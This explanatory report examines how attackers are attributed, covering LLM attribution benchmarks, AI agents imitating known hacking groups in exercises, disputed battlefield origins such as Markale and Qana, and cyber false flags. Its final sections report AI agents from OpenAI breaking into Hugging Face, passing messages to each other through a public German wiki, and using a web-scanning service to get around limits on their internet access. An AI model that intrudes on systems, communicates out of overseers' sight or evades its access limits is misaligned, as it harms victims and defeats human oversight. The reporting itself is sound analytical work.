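Some developers ask models to infer the attacker, and several report good accuracy. In *AURA*, a language model receives a list of techniques, malicious programs, servers and dates. The system searches 2,199 older reports for similar attacks, then picks the most likely group and explains its choice. Its developers took reasonable precautions to prevent the models from recalling or looking up the answers. They tested it on reports published after the models' training data ended, and they switched off web search.

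The system's best accuracy for naming the group, the 63% mentioned earlier, comes from only 30 test reports. It got 19 right, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 78%. The developers also counted a case as correct if any of three attempts gave the right answer. If the attempts were independent and every case were equally hard, a system with only 28% accuracy per attempt would score 63%. The tested system's accuracy per attempt is probably higher than 28%, because a model tends to repeat its answers, but a defender who asks once should expect less than 63%.

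The test evidence was also much cleaner than what an investigator sees on the first day. GPT-4o, which got the best result, had itself extracted the evidence from vendors' finished reports, whose writers had already separated the attacker's traces from ordinary activity. In two of the published mistakes, the system confused groups from the same country, choosing APT29 instead of APT28 and Kimsuky instead of Lazarus. That helps explain why GPT-4o named the right country in 87% of cases. The system's explanations didn't help in spotting mistakes, because it gave plausible reasons for wrong answers too. One reason it gave for choosing Kimsuky was that web addresses in the evidence resembled those of a South Korean email provider.

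*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* compares 15 models on a range of tasks. GPT-5 linked threats to the right group in 89% of cases but attributed whole campaigns correctly in only 71%. Its F1 score for detecting false flags was 0.68, the highest of the 15, and the lowest was 0.29. Even these scores may be too high, because testers can label a false flag only after somebody has exposed it, and until then the answer key lists the wrong group.

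The format of the questions can also make attribution look easier than it is. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts almost never attribute a breach by answering a multiple-choice question. Its own test is more realistic, built from the daily work of analysts at a large technology company. But its task on attackers doesn't measure attribution either, because experts grade how well a model writes a profile of the attacker, not whether it could identify the attacker from evidence.

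Adamov and Carlsson (2025) make the boldest claim, that AI with proper training can solve the attribution problem. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, they gave classifiers and ChatGPT evidence from a January 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government, which earlier reports had attributed to Ember Bear, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Some of the evidence also matched Sandworm, another unit of the same service, but the models found strong evidence for Ember Bear, especially after further training or with additional intelligence. A single case can't support such a general claim, particularly when the researchers knew the answer in advance and could choose what extra information to supply.

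### AI agents posing as known groups

Automated attribution would be harder if attackers could easily imitate one another. *Synthetic APTs*, from June 2026, describes 20 exercises in which AI agents attacked practice networks while posing as one of five groups (APT28, APT29, APT41, APT44 or Lazarus). All the attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions based on the public ATT&CK page of the group they were imitating. Other AI agents defended the networks. In each of ten exercises on a simulated company network, the attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines. In the other ten, on a simulated military network divided into well-separated parts, they made almost no progress and showed little behavior specific to any group.

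On the company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used also appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The share ranged from 21 of 38 techniques for Lazarus to 33 of 41 for APT29. *Synthetic APTs* concludes that people could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and its subtitle includes the phrase "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution".

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A high match with one profile means little if many profiles list the same techniques. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, found that 79 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK had tricked victims into opening a malicious file. An intruder who did only that would match 79 profiles with 100% precision. To judge how well the agent imitated APT28, we would also need to know how closely its techniques matched the other groups' profiles, which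 the 55–80% figure does not measure.

The imitations were also incomplete. The agents used at most 34% of the techniques that were in each profile and possible on the practice networks. They used no custom malware, which is often more distinctive than a group's techniques. The model that carried out the attacks also drafted the lists of techniques from the logs. A person checked the lists, but the model may have tended to describe its actions in terms that fitted its assigned role.

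*Synthetic APTs* says that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". All five impostors began in much the same way. In eight of the ten exercises on the company network, they took over the same security tool, a habit that none of the five profiles includes. Analysts might well be unable to say which group such an agent was posing as, but that doesn't mean they would be convinced it was APT28. The shared habit might even help them recognise that an AI agent was responsible. We can't tell how analysts would have reacted, because none were asked to identify the attackers.

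TTPs were often weak evidence even before AI agents could copy them. Saha and colleagues found that only 34% of the 152 groups in ATT&CK had a technique that no other group used. More of the groups, 73%, used software unique to them, but in Malpedia, a catalogue of 800 groups, only 24% did. After combining both catalogues and adding details from the underlying reports, they still found nothing unique about 64% of the groups.

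Some behaviour that looks unique to one group probably isn't, because the records are incomplete. Nearly half the techniques in ATT&CK have no known group attached to them. But several common behaviours together can point to one group, so the lack of a unique technique doesn't rule out attribution by TTPs.

AI agents may still make imitation much easier. Even a small share of copied attacks makes an attribution much less certain, as the earlier example with three clues illustrated. The exercises suggest that an attacker can now copy part of a group's profile with little more than a written instruction, but they don't measure how many attackers will do so. A direct test of deception would mix the agents' logs with logs from real intrusions, remove the names, and ask experienced analysts who was responsible and how sure they were.

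## Battlefield cases in which the origin was wrong or disputed

In a war, nobody has a record of the true origins to check against, as the testers did at Yuma. When people dispute where a shell or missile came from, the best substitute is usually an inquiry by a court, a prosecutor or the United Nations, which often comes months or years later. Inquiries also sometimes disagree.

### A market behind two front lines

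On 5 February 1994, a 120 mm mortar bomb exploded in the Markale market in Sarajevo, a city that Bosnian Serb forces were besieging. It killed 66 civilians and wounded 140, according to Detektor (2015), a Bosnian news site that covers war crimes trials. Investigators had to work from the crater, and they disagreed on almost every measurement. The appeal judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ICTY (2006), lists their estimates, most of which were ranges: five for the bomb's bearing, six for its angle of descent, three for the depth of the crater and three for the distance the bomb had travelled.

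The disagreement about the bearing made little difference, because every plausible bearing, from 18 to 25 degrees, crossed the Bosnian government's front line 2,300 m from the market and the Serb front line 2,600 m from it. Identifying who fired the bomb therefore depended on how far it had flown. Serb forces had probably fired it if it came from more than 2,600 m away, and government forces probably had if it came from less than 2,300 m away.

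The answer depended mainly on the angle of descent, because a bomb that falls more steeply at a given speed has come from nearer.

| Source of the estimate | Angle of descent |
|---|---|
| Two UN inspectors | At most 62° |
| The defence's expert | 55.6–62.5° |
| A Bosnian inspector | 55–65° |
| Another UN inspector | 67–73° |

A difference of a few degrees in the angle of descent could move the mortar's inferred position across the front line. A bomb that landed at 65 degrees after flying 3,000 m would have come from the Serb side. The simple range formula for craters, which ignores air resistance and any difference in height, gives a range of only about 2,190 m for a bomb that landed at the same speed but at 73 degrees, which would put the mortar on the government side.

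The UN peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, concluded that it couldn't estimate the angle accurately enough. It put the distance at between 300 and 5,551 m and said that either side could have fired. Michael Gaultier, who led its team, examined the scene six days after the explosion and later testified that both armies had suitable mortars within range. According to Detektor (2012), another UN officer, who had not visited the market himself, told the tribunal that nobody could reliably determine the angle or direction because someone had removed the remains of the bomb from the crater before the investigation was finished.

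NATO acted before UNPROFOR finished its report, which took ten days. Four days after the explosion, NATO demanded that Serb forces pull their heavy weapons back 20 km from the city or put them under UN control, and it threatened air strikes. It also told the Bosnian government to put its heavy weapons in the area under UN control. These demands on both sides made sense even if nobody could prove who had fired.

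Nearly ten years later, a majority of the trial judges in the case of the Serb general Stanislav Galić found that the angle was no more than 65 degrees and that the bomb came from Serb-held territory. The ICTY's appeal judges criticised parts of this reasoning. For example, the trial judges had misread the UNPROFOR report as endorsing two inspectors' findings, and may have had the wrong bearing. The appeal judges still upheld the finding, because they had to decide only whether a reasonable court could have reached it. Judges in the later trials of Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić also placed the mortar on the Serb side.

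UNPROFOR and the judges were partly answering different questions. UNPROFOR asked what the physical evidence could prove, while the judges could also consider testimony and earlier shelling of the area. The judges' conclusion is probably right, but reaching it took far more time and evidence than a commander would have when deciding whether to fire back.

A second attack on the market on 28 August 1995 killed 34 civilians and wounded 78, according to IWPR's *Siege of Sarajevo Conviction Upheld*. This time the UN had a mortar-locating radar in the area, but it recorded no launch. The bomb may have passed below the radar's beam, but the lack of a detection could also support the claim that someone had planted explosives instead. A steep shot would have climbed higher than a flatter one from the same distance, so if a bomb was fired, the lack of a detection slightly favors a flat path.

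UNPROFOR's confidential report blamed Serb forces, and NATO began bombing them two days after the attack. The tribunal convicted the Serb commander Dragomir Milošević over the shelling, but its appeal judges overturned that part of the conviction because he was in hospital in Belgrade at the time. They did not clear his troops.

### The right mortar at Qana

At Qana, in southern Lebanon, the radar appears to have found the right place. On 18 April 1996 more than 800 Lebanese civilians were sheltering from Israeli bombardment in a UN compound there. In *Letter dated 7 May 1996 from the Secretary-General*, Boutros-Ghali (1996) sent the Security Council the findings of his military adviser, Major-General Franklin van Kappen, who had visited the site and questioned witnesses and Israeli officers.

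Mortar bombs from Qana had landed within 40 m of an Israeli patrol. At 13:52 and 13:58, Israeli radar located two firing points in the village and automatically sent its data to the regional headquarters (Northern Command) and an artillery battalion. The first point was about 200 m south-west of the compound, and Van Kappen's team later found that Hezbollah fighters had fired a mortar from 220 m south-west of its centre. The second point matched a site from which the fighters had launched rockets.

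Before firing, the battalion's officers checked a map, saw that one target was only 200 to 300 m from the UN position, and asked Northern Command what to do. Northern Command checked again, but a pin on its map marked the UN compound about 100 m too far north, and its staff measured to the pin without allowing for the compound's size. They estimated the distance at about 350 m when it was 180 m, a larger error than the battalion's, and Northern Command gave permission to fire.

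The guns opened fire at 14:07, 15 minutes after the radar's first report. One battery fired 38 shells at the mortar site. Van Kappen found evidence of 13 explosions inside or directly above the compound and four more very close to it. Amnesty International's *Unlawful Killings During Operation Grapes of Wrath* puts the civilian death toll at 102.

Israeli officers said that a few shells had overshot. Van Kappen thought this unlikely, because the impacts formed two separate groups centred about 140 m apart, while guns aimed at one point should have produced a single group. The officers also said that the crews had used shells fused to burst in the air in random order, but those shells had exploded almost entirely around the compound. Witnesses noticed the fire shift from the mortar site to the compound, and a videotape showed an Israeli drone and a helicopter over the area, after repeated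 denials that any such aircraft had been there. Van Kappen concluded that gross technical or procedural errors were an unlikely cause, but he couldn't rule them out.

The Israeli army then corrected parts of its account. Brigadier-General Dan Harel, its director of artillery, disclosed the map error and said that the drone had reached Qana only after the shelling. He couldn't explain the two groups of impacts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Disputes Israel on Shelling* reported that Israel's foreign minister, Ehud Barak, called the UN finding "absurd".

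The misplaced pin helps to explain why headquarters approved the target, but not why so many shells hit the compound. The dispute over intent still matters in judging those who fired. Even on the Israeli account, though, firing was dangerous. Harel said that a second battery had received correct data for the rocket site and missed it by about 150 m, for reasons he couldn't explain. With errors of that size, a gap of 180 m gave the people in the compound little protection, and a more accurate point of origin would not have widened it.

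The Israeli officers also said that they hadn't known civilians were in the compound. The radar could not have shown this, and van Kappen considered it irrelevant because a UN compound was not a legitimate target in any case. Commanders have a legal duty to verify what they are attacking, which requires more than the coordinates of a mortar.

### Two lines that crossed at a base

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013) reports that the attacks hit two areas 16 km apart. UN inspectors reached the western area five days later and the eastern one after a week, according to their mission's report to the United Nations (2013). Their mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them, but they also measured the direction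 from which some of the rockets had arrived.

The day after the UN published the report, Human Rights Watch (2013) drew two of these bearings on a map, one from a rocket in Moadamiya, in the west, and one from a larger rocket in Ein Tarma, in the east. They crossed at a Syrian Republican Guard base about 9.5 km from each place. Human Rights Watch thought the evidence strongly suggested that the government was to blame, and said the bearings "may even help identify the location" of the launch.

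The crossing looked more precise than it was. Any two lines on a map cross somewhere unless they are parallel, so the crossing alone doesn't show that the rockets came from the same place. It is informative mainly because it fell on a military base, but Damascus had several. A 5-degree bearing error moves a line sideways by more than 800 m at that distance. With some allowance for error, at least one of the lines could also have led to the government's air base at Mezzeh.

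The larger rocket's range was a more serious problem. In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a weapons specialist, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that it could fly only about 2 km, because its motor was small for such a bulky warhead. Åke Sellström, who had led the UN inspectors, had already called 2 km a fair guess. If so, this rocket could not have come from the base, which was more than 9 km away. The smaller rocket in Moadamiya might still have come from there, but the point where the two lines crossed would no longer indicate a shared launch site.

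This left the launch point uncertain, but it didn't show that the opposition was responsible. Lloyd and Postol used their estimate to dispute the US government's account of where the rockets had come from. The area within 2 km of the impacts includes ground near a front line, where small errors in the range or in maps of who held which street can change which side appears to have fired, as at Markale.

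Most of the case against the government did not depend on whether the rockets were fired from the base. Human Rights Watch argued that an accident with opposition chemicals could not explain deaths in two places 16 km apart or the rocket damage at both. A UN commission of inquiry later reported that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's chemical stockpile. Investigators could therefore be fairly confident about who was responsible without knowing the launch point. Anyone who wanted to strike the launcher would have needed the launch point, but the published estimate was probably several kilometres out for at least one of the rockets.

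### Missiles and a house in Poland

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, a few kilometres from the border, and killed two people. Within hours the Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. The Polish foreign ministry called the missile "Russian-made".

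That description was broadly true of the weapon but misleading about who had fired it. Both Russia and Ukraine used the S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence missile. President Joe Biden soon said the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, and the head of NATO, Jens Stoltenberg, said the missile was probably Ukrainian and had been fired at incoming Russian weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky at first insisted that it wasn't Ukrainian. The Associated Press withdrew its story.

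Poland had meanwhile raised the readiness of some of its forces and considered asking for formal consultations with its NATO allies, but then decided it didn't need them. No one had acted on the first report by firing at Russia, so the main effect of the error was a day of alarm. Waiting a day was also relatively easy and put few people at risk, because there had been a single explosion and there was no sign of a continuing attack on Poland. The Israeli patrol near Qana was under mortar fire and had much less time.

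A missile's type is better evidence of who fired it when only one side has that type. On 20 November 2026, three objects fell in Poland during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine. Initial reports described two missiles and a drone. Two days later, after examining debris, prosecutors made a preliminary finding that all three were Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to DeCamp's *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland* (2026). Ukraine doesn't operate the Kh-101, so the missile type largely settles who fired them, though not whether Russia meant them to land in Poland.

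It took a year to establish what had damaged a house in the Polish village of Wyryki-Wola. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish F-16 and Dutch F-35 fighters took off to intercept them. Something tore through the roof while the owners were at home. They were unhurt, and one of them said that a drone had hit the house. The explanation then changed several times.

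| Date | Account of what hit the house |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | A Russian drone, later "an unidentified object" |
| Mid-September 2025 | An unexploded AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16 |
| Late September 2025 | A missile, probably from a Dutch F-35 |
| 10 September 2026 | An AIM-9X missile from a Dutch F-35, whose warhead exploded |

Meduza (2025) attributes the mid-September account to unnamed sources in Polish security agencies. The account was right about the most important point, that an allied missile had hit the house, but wrong about the type of missile, the aircraft, the country that flew it and whether the warhead had exploded. The Polish news site Onet then identified the aircraft as probably Dutch, according to Fakti's *Missile that hit house in Poland was probably fired by Dutch F-35* (2025).

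The last row is the current official finding. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) explains that Polish officers didn't know at first which aircraft had fired the stray shot. The two types of fighter carry the same kinds of missile, and together they fired three that night. Prosecutors closed the case because the pilot and commanders had acted within their authority. Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) adds that the pilot fired on a direct order from the Polish operational commander. Prosecutors haven't disclosed whether the missile simply missed or malfunctioned, and the answer may be in the classified part of their decision.

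At least 19 drones had crossed the border and the defenders had fired three missiles, so a drone was a natural first guess. Most of the drones were unarmed decoys, according to PCH24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026). If only three had carried explosives, and each drone or missile was equally likely to hit the house, an explosion on the roof would have been as likely to come from a missile as from a drone. The number of objects in the air is a poor base rate unless it counts only those that could have caused the damage.

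Prosecutors had less success with the drones themselves. They worked out where the drones had taken off, but in October 2026 they closed that investigation too. According to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), the formal reason was that they could not identify a perpetrator, although the drones were Russian. An intelligence service could reasonably blame Russia on this evidence, but prosecutors could not bring charges without identifying a person responsible.

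### An interceptor over Bahrain

On 9 March 2026, ten days into the US war with Iran, an explosion injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra. The same day, the US military command for the region announced that an Iranian drone had struck a residential area. Bahrain first acknowledged that a Patriot air defence missile was involved nearly two weeks later, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*.

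The admission came in response to questions about a study later published in full as *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026). The study's main evidence was a video of a Patriot missile flying unusually low before it disappeared behind a building. A bright flash followed 1.3 seconds later.

They used the building to estimate the missile's height. Its roof was about 6 m above the person filming and 170 m away, so the line of sight over it rose at 2 degrees. Lewis and colleagues drew lines from the possible launchers to the damaged homes and found that the missile was 5.4 to 6.1 km from the camera when it disappeared. At that distance, the line of sight is about 200 m above the camera. Adding the camera's height above sea level and correcting for the curve of the Earth put the missile at roughly 240 m above sea level, and it was already descending.

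They then estimated where the flash occurred. They put the missile's speed at 1.1 to 1.3 km per second, which would take it 1,400 to 1,700 m in 1.3 seconds. When it disappeared, it was between 1,000 and 1,700 m short of the damage, depending on which launcher had fired it. The flash could have been anywhere from 300 m short of the damaged homes to 700 m beyond them. This range is consistent with an explosion over the neighbourhood but too wide to confirm one. The calculation also used the damaged homes to work out the missile's path, so it isn't fully independent evidence that the missile exploded above them.

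The damage is stronger evidence. Lewis and colleagues found no crater, although an Iranian Shahed-136 drone usually explodes on impact. The blast spread over several streets, and fragments pierced a house about 120 m farther along the line from the battery, as expected from the warhead of a moving missile. They also saw no drone wreckage, but they relied on satellite images and material published by residents and the authorities.

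To identify the operator, they looked at the battery's history and its site. The battery had been there since at least 2009, but Bahrain owned no Patriots before 2024. The site also resembled American ones elsewhere in the Gulf. This is good circumstantial evidence that American troops were operating the battery.

Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations. They favoured a failure in which the battery fired two missiles at a target and the second went astray. The missile might instead have hit a real drone at low altitude, or missed the drone, which then exploded by itself. Or the battery might have fired at a false radar return, in which case there was no attack on the neighbourhood. Bahrain's government said that the missile had hit a drone in mid-air and saved lives, according to Middle East Online's *Doubts grow over Bahrain blast as experts challenge drone narrative*. The government's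 explanation fits the video, but nobody had produced debris from a drone.

Lewis and colleagues had "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot passed over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion, but wrote only that they "believe" it caused most of the damage. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, attached the confidence level to the cause of the explosion in its summary of the case. This small change applies the confidence level to the next step of the inference, where the evidence is weaker.

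### Failures that get an inquiry

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. Qana shows that an accurate radar fix and a check by senior officers are not always enough to protect the people near a gun. We also can't assume, after Wyryki, that damage during an enemy attack is the enemy's work.

These cases can't show how often such errors occur, because nobody knows how many similar attributions were right. Suppose armies locate 10,000 firing points and get 1% of them wrong. If the public learns of half the errors but only one in a thousand of the correct results, it will hear of 50 errors and about 10 successes. Someone who counted the published cases would conclude that the method fails five times in six, when it fails once in a hundred.

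A list of famous cases overstates the share of errors among all attributions, but it may also leave out most of the errors. If return fire lands on an empty hillside, nobody may learn that the coordinates were wrong, and an army that hits a remote village may face no inquiry. The inquiries described here happened largely because the victims or witnesses were hard to ignore. The site hit at Qana was a UN compound, Wyryki-Wola is in a NATO country with independent prosecutors and newspapers, and someone in Bahrain happened to be filming.

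Famous cases also tend to be difficult. People still argue about Markale partly because the two front lines were only 300 m apart. If they had been 5 km apart, the same crater might have settled the matter, and far fewer people would have heard of the dispute over its angle. To estimate an error rate, an army would have to draw a random sample of its radar's reports, including those that led to no complaint, and send someone to check what was at each location.

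## Cyber cases in which the attacker was misidentified or unknown

Famous hacking cases show where investigators went wrong, but like famous shellings, they can't be used to estimate an error rate. In two of the best-known early cases, the technical evidence was accurate but investigators drew the wrong conclusions from it.

### An address and a crisis

In February 1998, as the United States was sending forces to the Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone began breaking into US military computers. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had coached them. The investigation was called Solar Sunrise.

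The provider in the Emirates was only a relay. The timing was also weak evidence, because amateurs broke into military computers even when there was no crisis. If amateurs caused an average of 0.5 such intrusions a month, and Iraq would have caused 0.2 a month during a crisis, then 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the intrusions in a crisis month would be Iraqi. On those invented figures, it was reasonable to investigate Iraq, but retaliating against Iraq would have hit the wrong party about seven times in ten.

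In November 2011, Illinois's state intelligence centre wrongly reported that hackers had broken into a small water utility near Springfield and destroyed a pump. The pump had failed, and the control system's logs showed a login from a Russian address five months earlier. The login was by Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped to set up the system. He was on holiday in Russia and had logged in under his own name because the utility had asked him for help. Nobody called him before the report went out. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion.

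The log correctly recorded both the address and the user. The analysts assumed that a login from Russia must be hostile, and then that it was connected to a pump failure five months later. One phone call would have corrected both assumptions, but better trace-back would not have helped.

### Identities planted on purpose

On the evening of 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist messages on its social media accounts in the name of a "CyberCaliphate". Islamist gunmen had attacked the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo three months before, so the claim was easy to believe, and French prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

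By June, suspicion had moved to APT28, the group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The security company FireEye had noticed that the CyberCaliphate's website was in the same block of internet addresses as servers that APT28 had used. This is better evidence than a slogan, which is easy to fake, but it isn't conclusive, because unrelated customers can rent neighbouring addresses. In 2018, Britain listed "CyberCaliphate" as a name for GRU hackers. France formally blamed the GRU for the attack in April 2025, ten years after it happened.

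The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea involved a much more elaborate forgery. Malicious software called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' website and the Wi-Fi at the opening ceremony. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found clues in the program that pointed to at least four different culprits.

| Clue | Suggested culprit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A file name like one from a bank theft, and the same way of wiping large files | Lazarus (North Korea) | Published reports described both |
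| 18.5% of its code in common with a password-stealing tool | APT3 (China) | The tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| A function for making encryption keys, reportedly seen only in one group's programs | APT10 (China) | A forger could copy a single function |
| Similar methods of spreading and of passing on stolen passwords | The makers of NotPetya (Russia) | Other attackers can use the same methods, and some related but unused code looked like a trap |

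These clues could not all be characteristic of one author. Talos concluded that the available evidence did not unambiguously identify the attacker, and questioned whether analysts should attribute attacks based on software alone.

Researchers at Kaspersky then found what looked like proof that Lazarus was responsible. When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's tools, the tools add a small block called the Rich header to the file. It lists the tool versions used and how many of the program's parts each one built. Many programmers don't know it exists, and unrelated programs seldom have identical headers unless the programs are small. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched the header in a Lazarus program.

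The researchers compared the header with the rest of the file and found that they didn't match. The header indicated that the component was built with a version of Microsoft's tools released in 1998. But the code referred to a Windows library that did not exist in 1998 and that programs built with later versions of the tools often refer to. Somebody had built the component with newer tools and then pasted the Lazarus header over the original.

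Most of the clues that Talos had listed could have innocent explanations, because programmers borrow code. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to transplant a Rich header, which does nothing to help the program run. The match therefore went from being the best evidence against Lazarus to being good evidence that someone wanted to frame Lazarus. It did not show who. (Lazarus could in theory have forged its own header badly in order to look framed, but that would be a strange way to avoid suspicion.)

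The evidence against Russia came from the servers behind the deceptive documents that the attackers had sent out beforehand. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, traced those servers to a web domain used in the 2016 hacking of US state election boards, which US prosecutors had attributed to the GRU. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya.

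So one of the four sets of clues, the resemblance to NotPetya, had pointed in the right direction. An analyst who reacted to the false flags by discarding every clue in the program would have discarded that one too.

### Somebody else's tools

In 2017 and 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, which it associated with Turla, a Russian espionage group. In October 2019 it corrected itself in a joint advisory with the US National Security Agency, explaining that the tools were very likely Iranian and that Turla had acquired them. Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's control systems and used them to reach the Iranians' victims. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly didn't know about it.

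Turla used tools and some control servers that really were Iranian, so a defender could have identified both correctly and still blamed the wrong country, with no need for planted evidence. Turla helped to expose itself by scanning networks in many countries for Iranian back doors, whose locations the Iranians should already have known.

Attackers also buy or steal tools from companies. According to Risky Business' *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time*, Google found Russian government espionage groups using attack code that commercial spyware vendors had developed. CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, an official US warning about a GRU unit, lists public scanning tools the unit used. It cautions readers not to treat their use as malicious without evidence that the unit was behind it.

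### Attributions that held up

Many attributions have survived later evidence, including some that relied partly on addresses. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant identified a group it called APT1 with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant had observed the group logging in to its attack servers 1,905 times, and 97% of the logins came from addresses in Shanghai, on computers set to simplified Chinese. A US grand jury indicted five officers of that unit in May 2014. The evidence was stronger than the single login from Russia in the Illinois case because it showed a consistent pattern over two years and Mandiant also had clues to individual members of the group.

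In June 2016 the company CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's computers. A day later someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it alone, and later said he was Romanian. According to the July 2018 US indictment of twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, someone using a Moscow server managed by a GRU unit searched the internet for several of the English phrases in Guccifer 2.0's first post hours before it appeared.

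In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four GRU men outside the headquarters of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The boot of their car held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. One of the men had kept a taxi receipt for a ride from a street beside a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport.

These confirmations aren't equally strong. Tenenbaum and the two Californians pleaded guilty, while the Chinese and Russian officers have only been accused in indictments and have not stood trial. Prosecutors may also start from the same technical evidence as the company whose attribution they seem to confirm. The search records and the taxi receipt are more persuasive because they came from the attackers' side and were not planted for an analyst to find.

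### How OpenAI found its own agents

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company was able to infer quite a lot from its own evidence. It wrote in its disclosure of 16 July 2026 that the attack appeared to come from a framework for AI security research, running in a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). That was a good inference, since the agents were taking a hacking test. But the company considered only two kinds of model that might be behind the agents, a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both suggest an outsider who had chosen to attack, and the company did not consider that a developer's own experiment might have gone wrong.

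OpenAI, meanwhile, did not know that it was looking at the same incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July, according to the report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

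On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while responding to the break-in. The companies might have been investigating the same incident, but this wasn't proof, because some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same account on the outside service. It is very unlikely that all three matches were a coincidence.

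OpenAI could have been quicker. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, its responders had traced an alert to agents taking the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July the responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal server, and they took the server offline. The leaders of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. The company had a detailed record of what its agents were doing, but somebody had to compare it with the victim's evidence to identify the attacker.

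### Names on a German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues searched the web for traces of other AI agents, and asked an AI model to suggest places where agents might leave them. Reuters reports that in late August they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The agents had been leaving each other answers and tips for web research tasks.

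Who was running them? TechSpot lists four clues that the researchers gave for OpenAI. Each has another possible explanation.

| Clue | Other explanation |
|---|---|
| Account names that refer to OpenAI | Anyone can choose such a name |
| Traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Azure has many other customers |
| Page requests from ChatGPT | Any user can ask ChatGPT to open a page |
| Visits from OpenAI's own addresses | Staff may only have been reading the wiki |

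According to Fortune (2026), roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26. A human intruder who signed in under his employer's name would look like an impostor. An agent that expects only other agents to read its messages has less reason to lie about where it comes from, but it may be mistaken. Language models sometimes name the wrong developer when asked who made them, partly because their training data includes text from other companies' models.

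The timing was stronger evidence, because the edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline, drawn from the researchers' work, in which the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and none after 22 June, apart from a short burst on another topic in early July. A prankster could have invented the names, but would have struggled to arrange visits from OpenAI's addresses and then stop editing at the right moment. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

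Satter and Seetharaman reviewed six sets of other investigators' findings for Reuters and report that many of the investigators had found further sites by matching strings of text from the wiki. But once the researchers had published their data in September, anyone could paste the same text into another site. A match in a record that an independent archive had dated to June doesn't have this problem.

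### Two intrusions attributed and one left open

On 23 September the research nonprofit Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of three attempted intrusions from May and June. The study used public records from urlquery.net, a service that opens web pages and checks them for threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their own internet access, so it had dated records of many of their requests.

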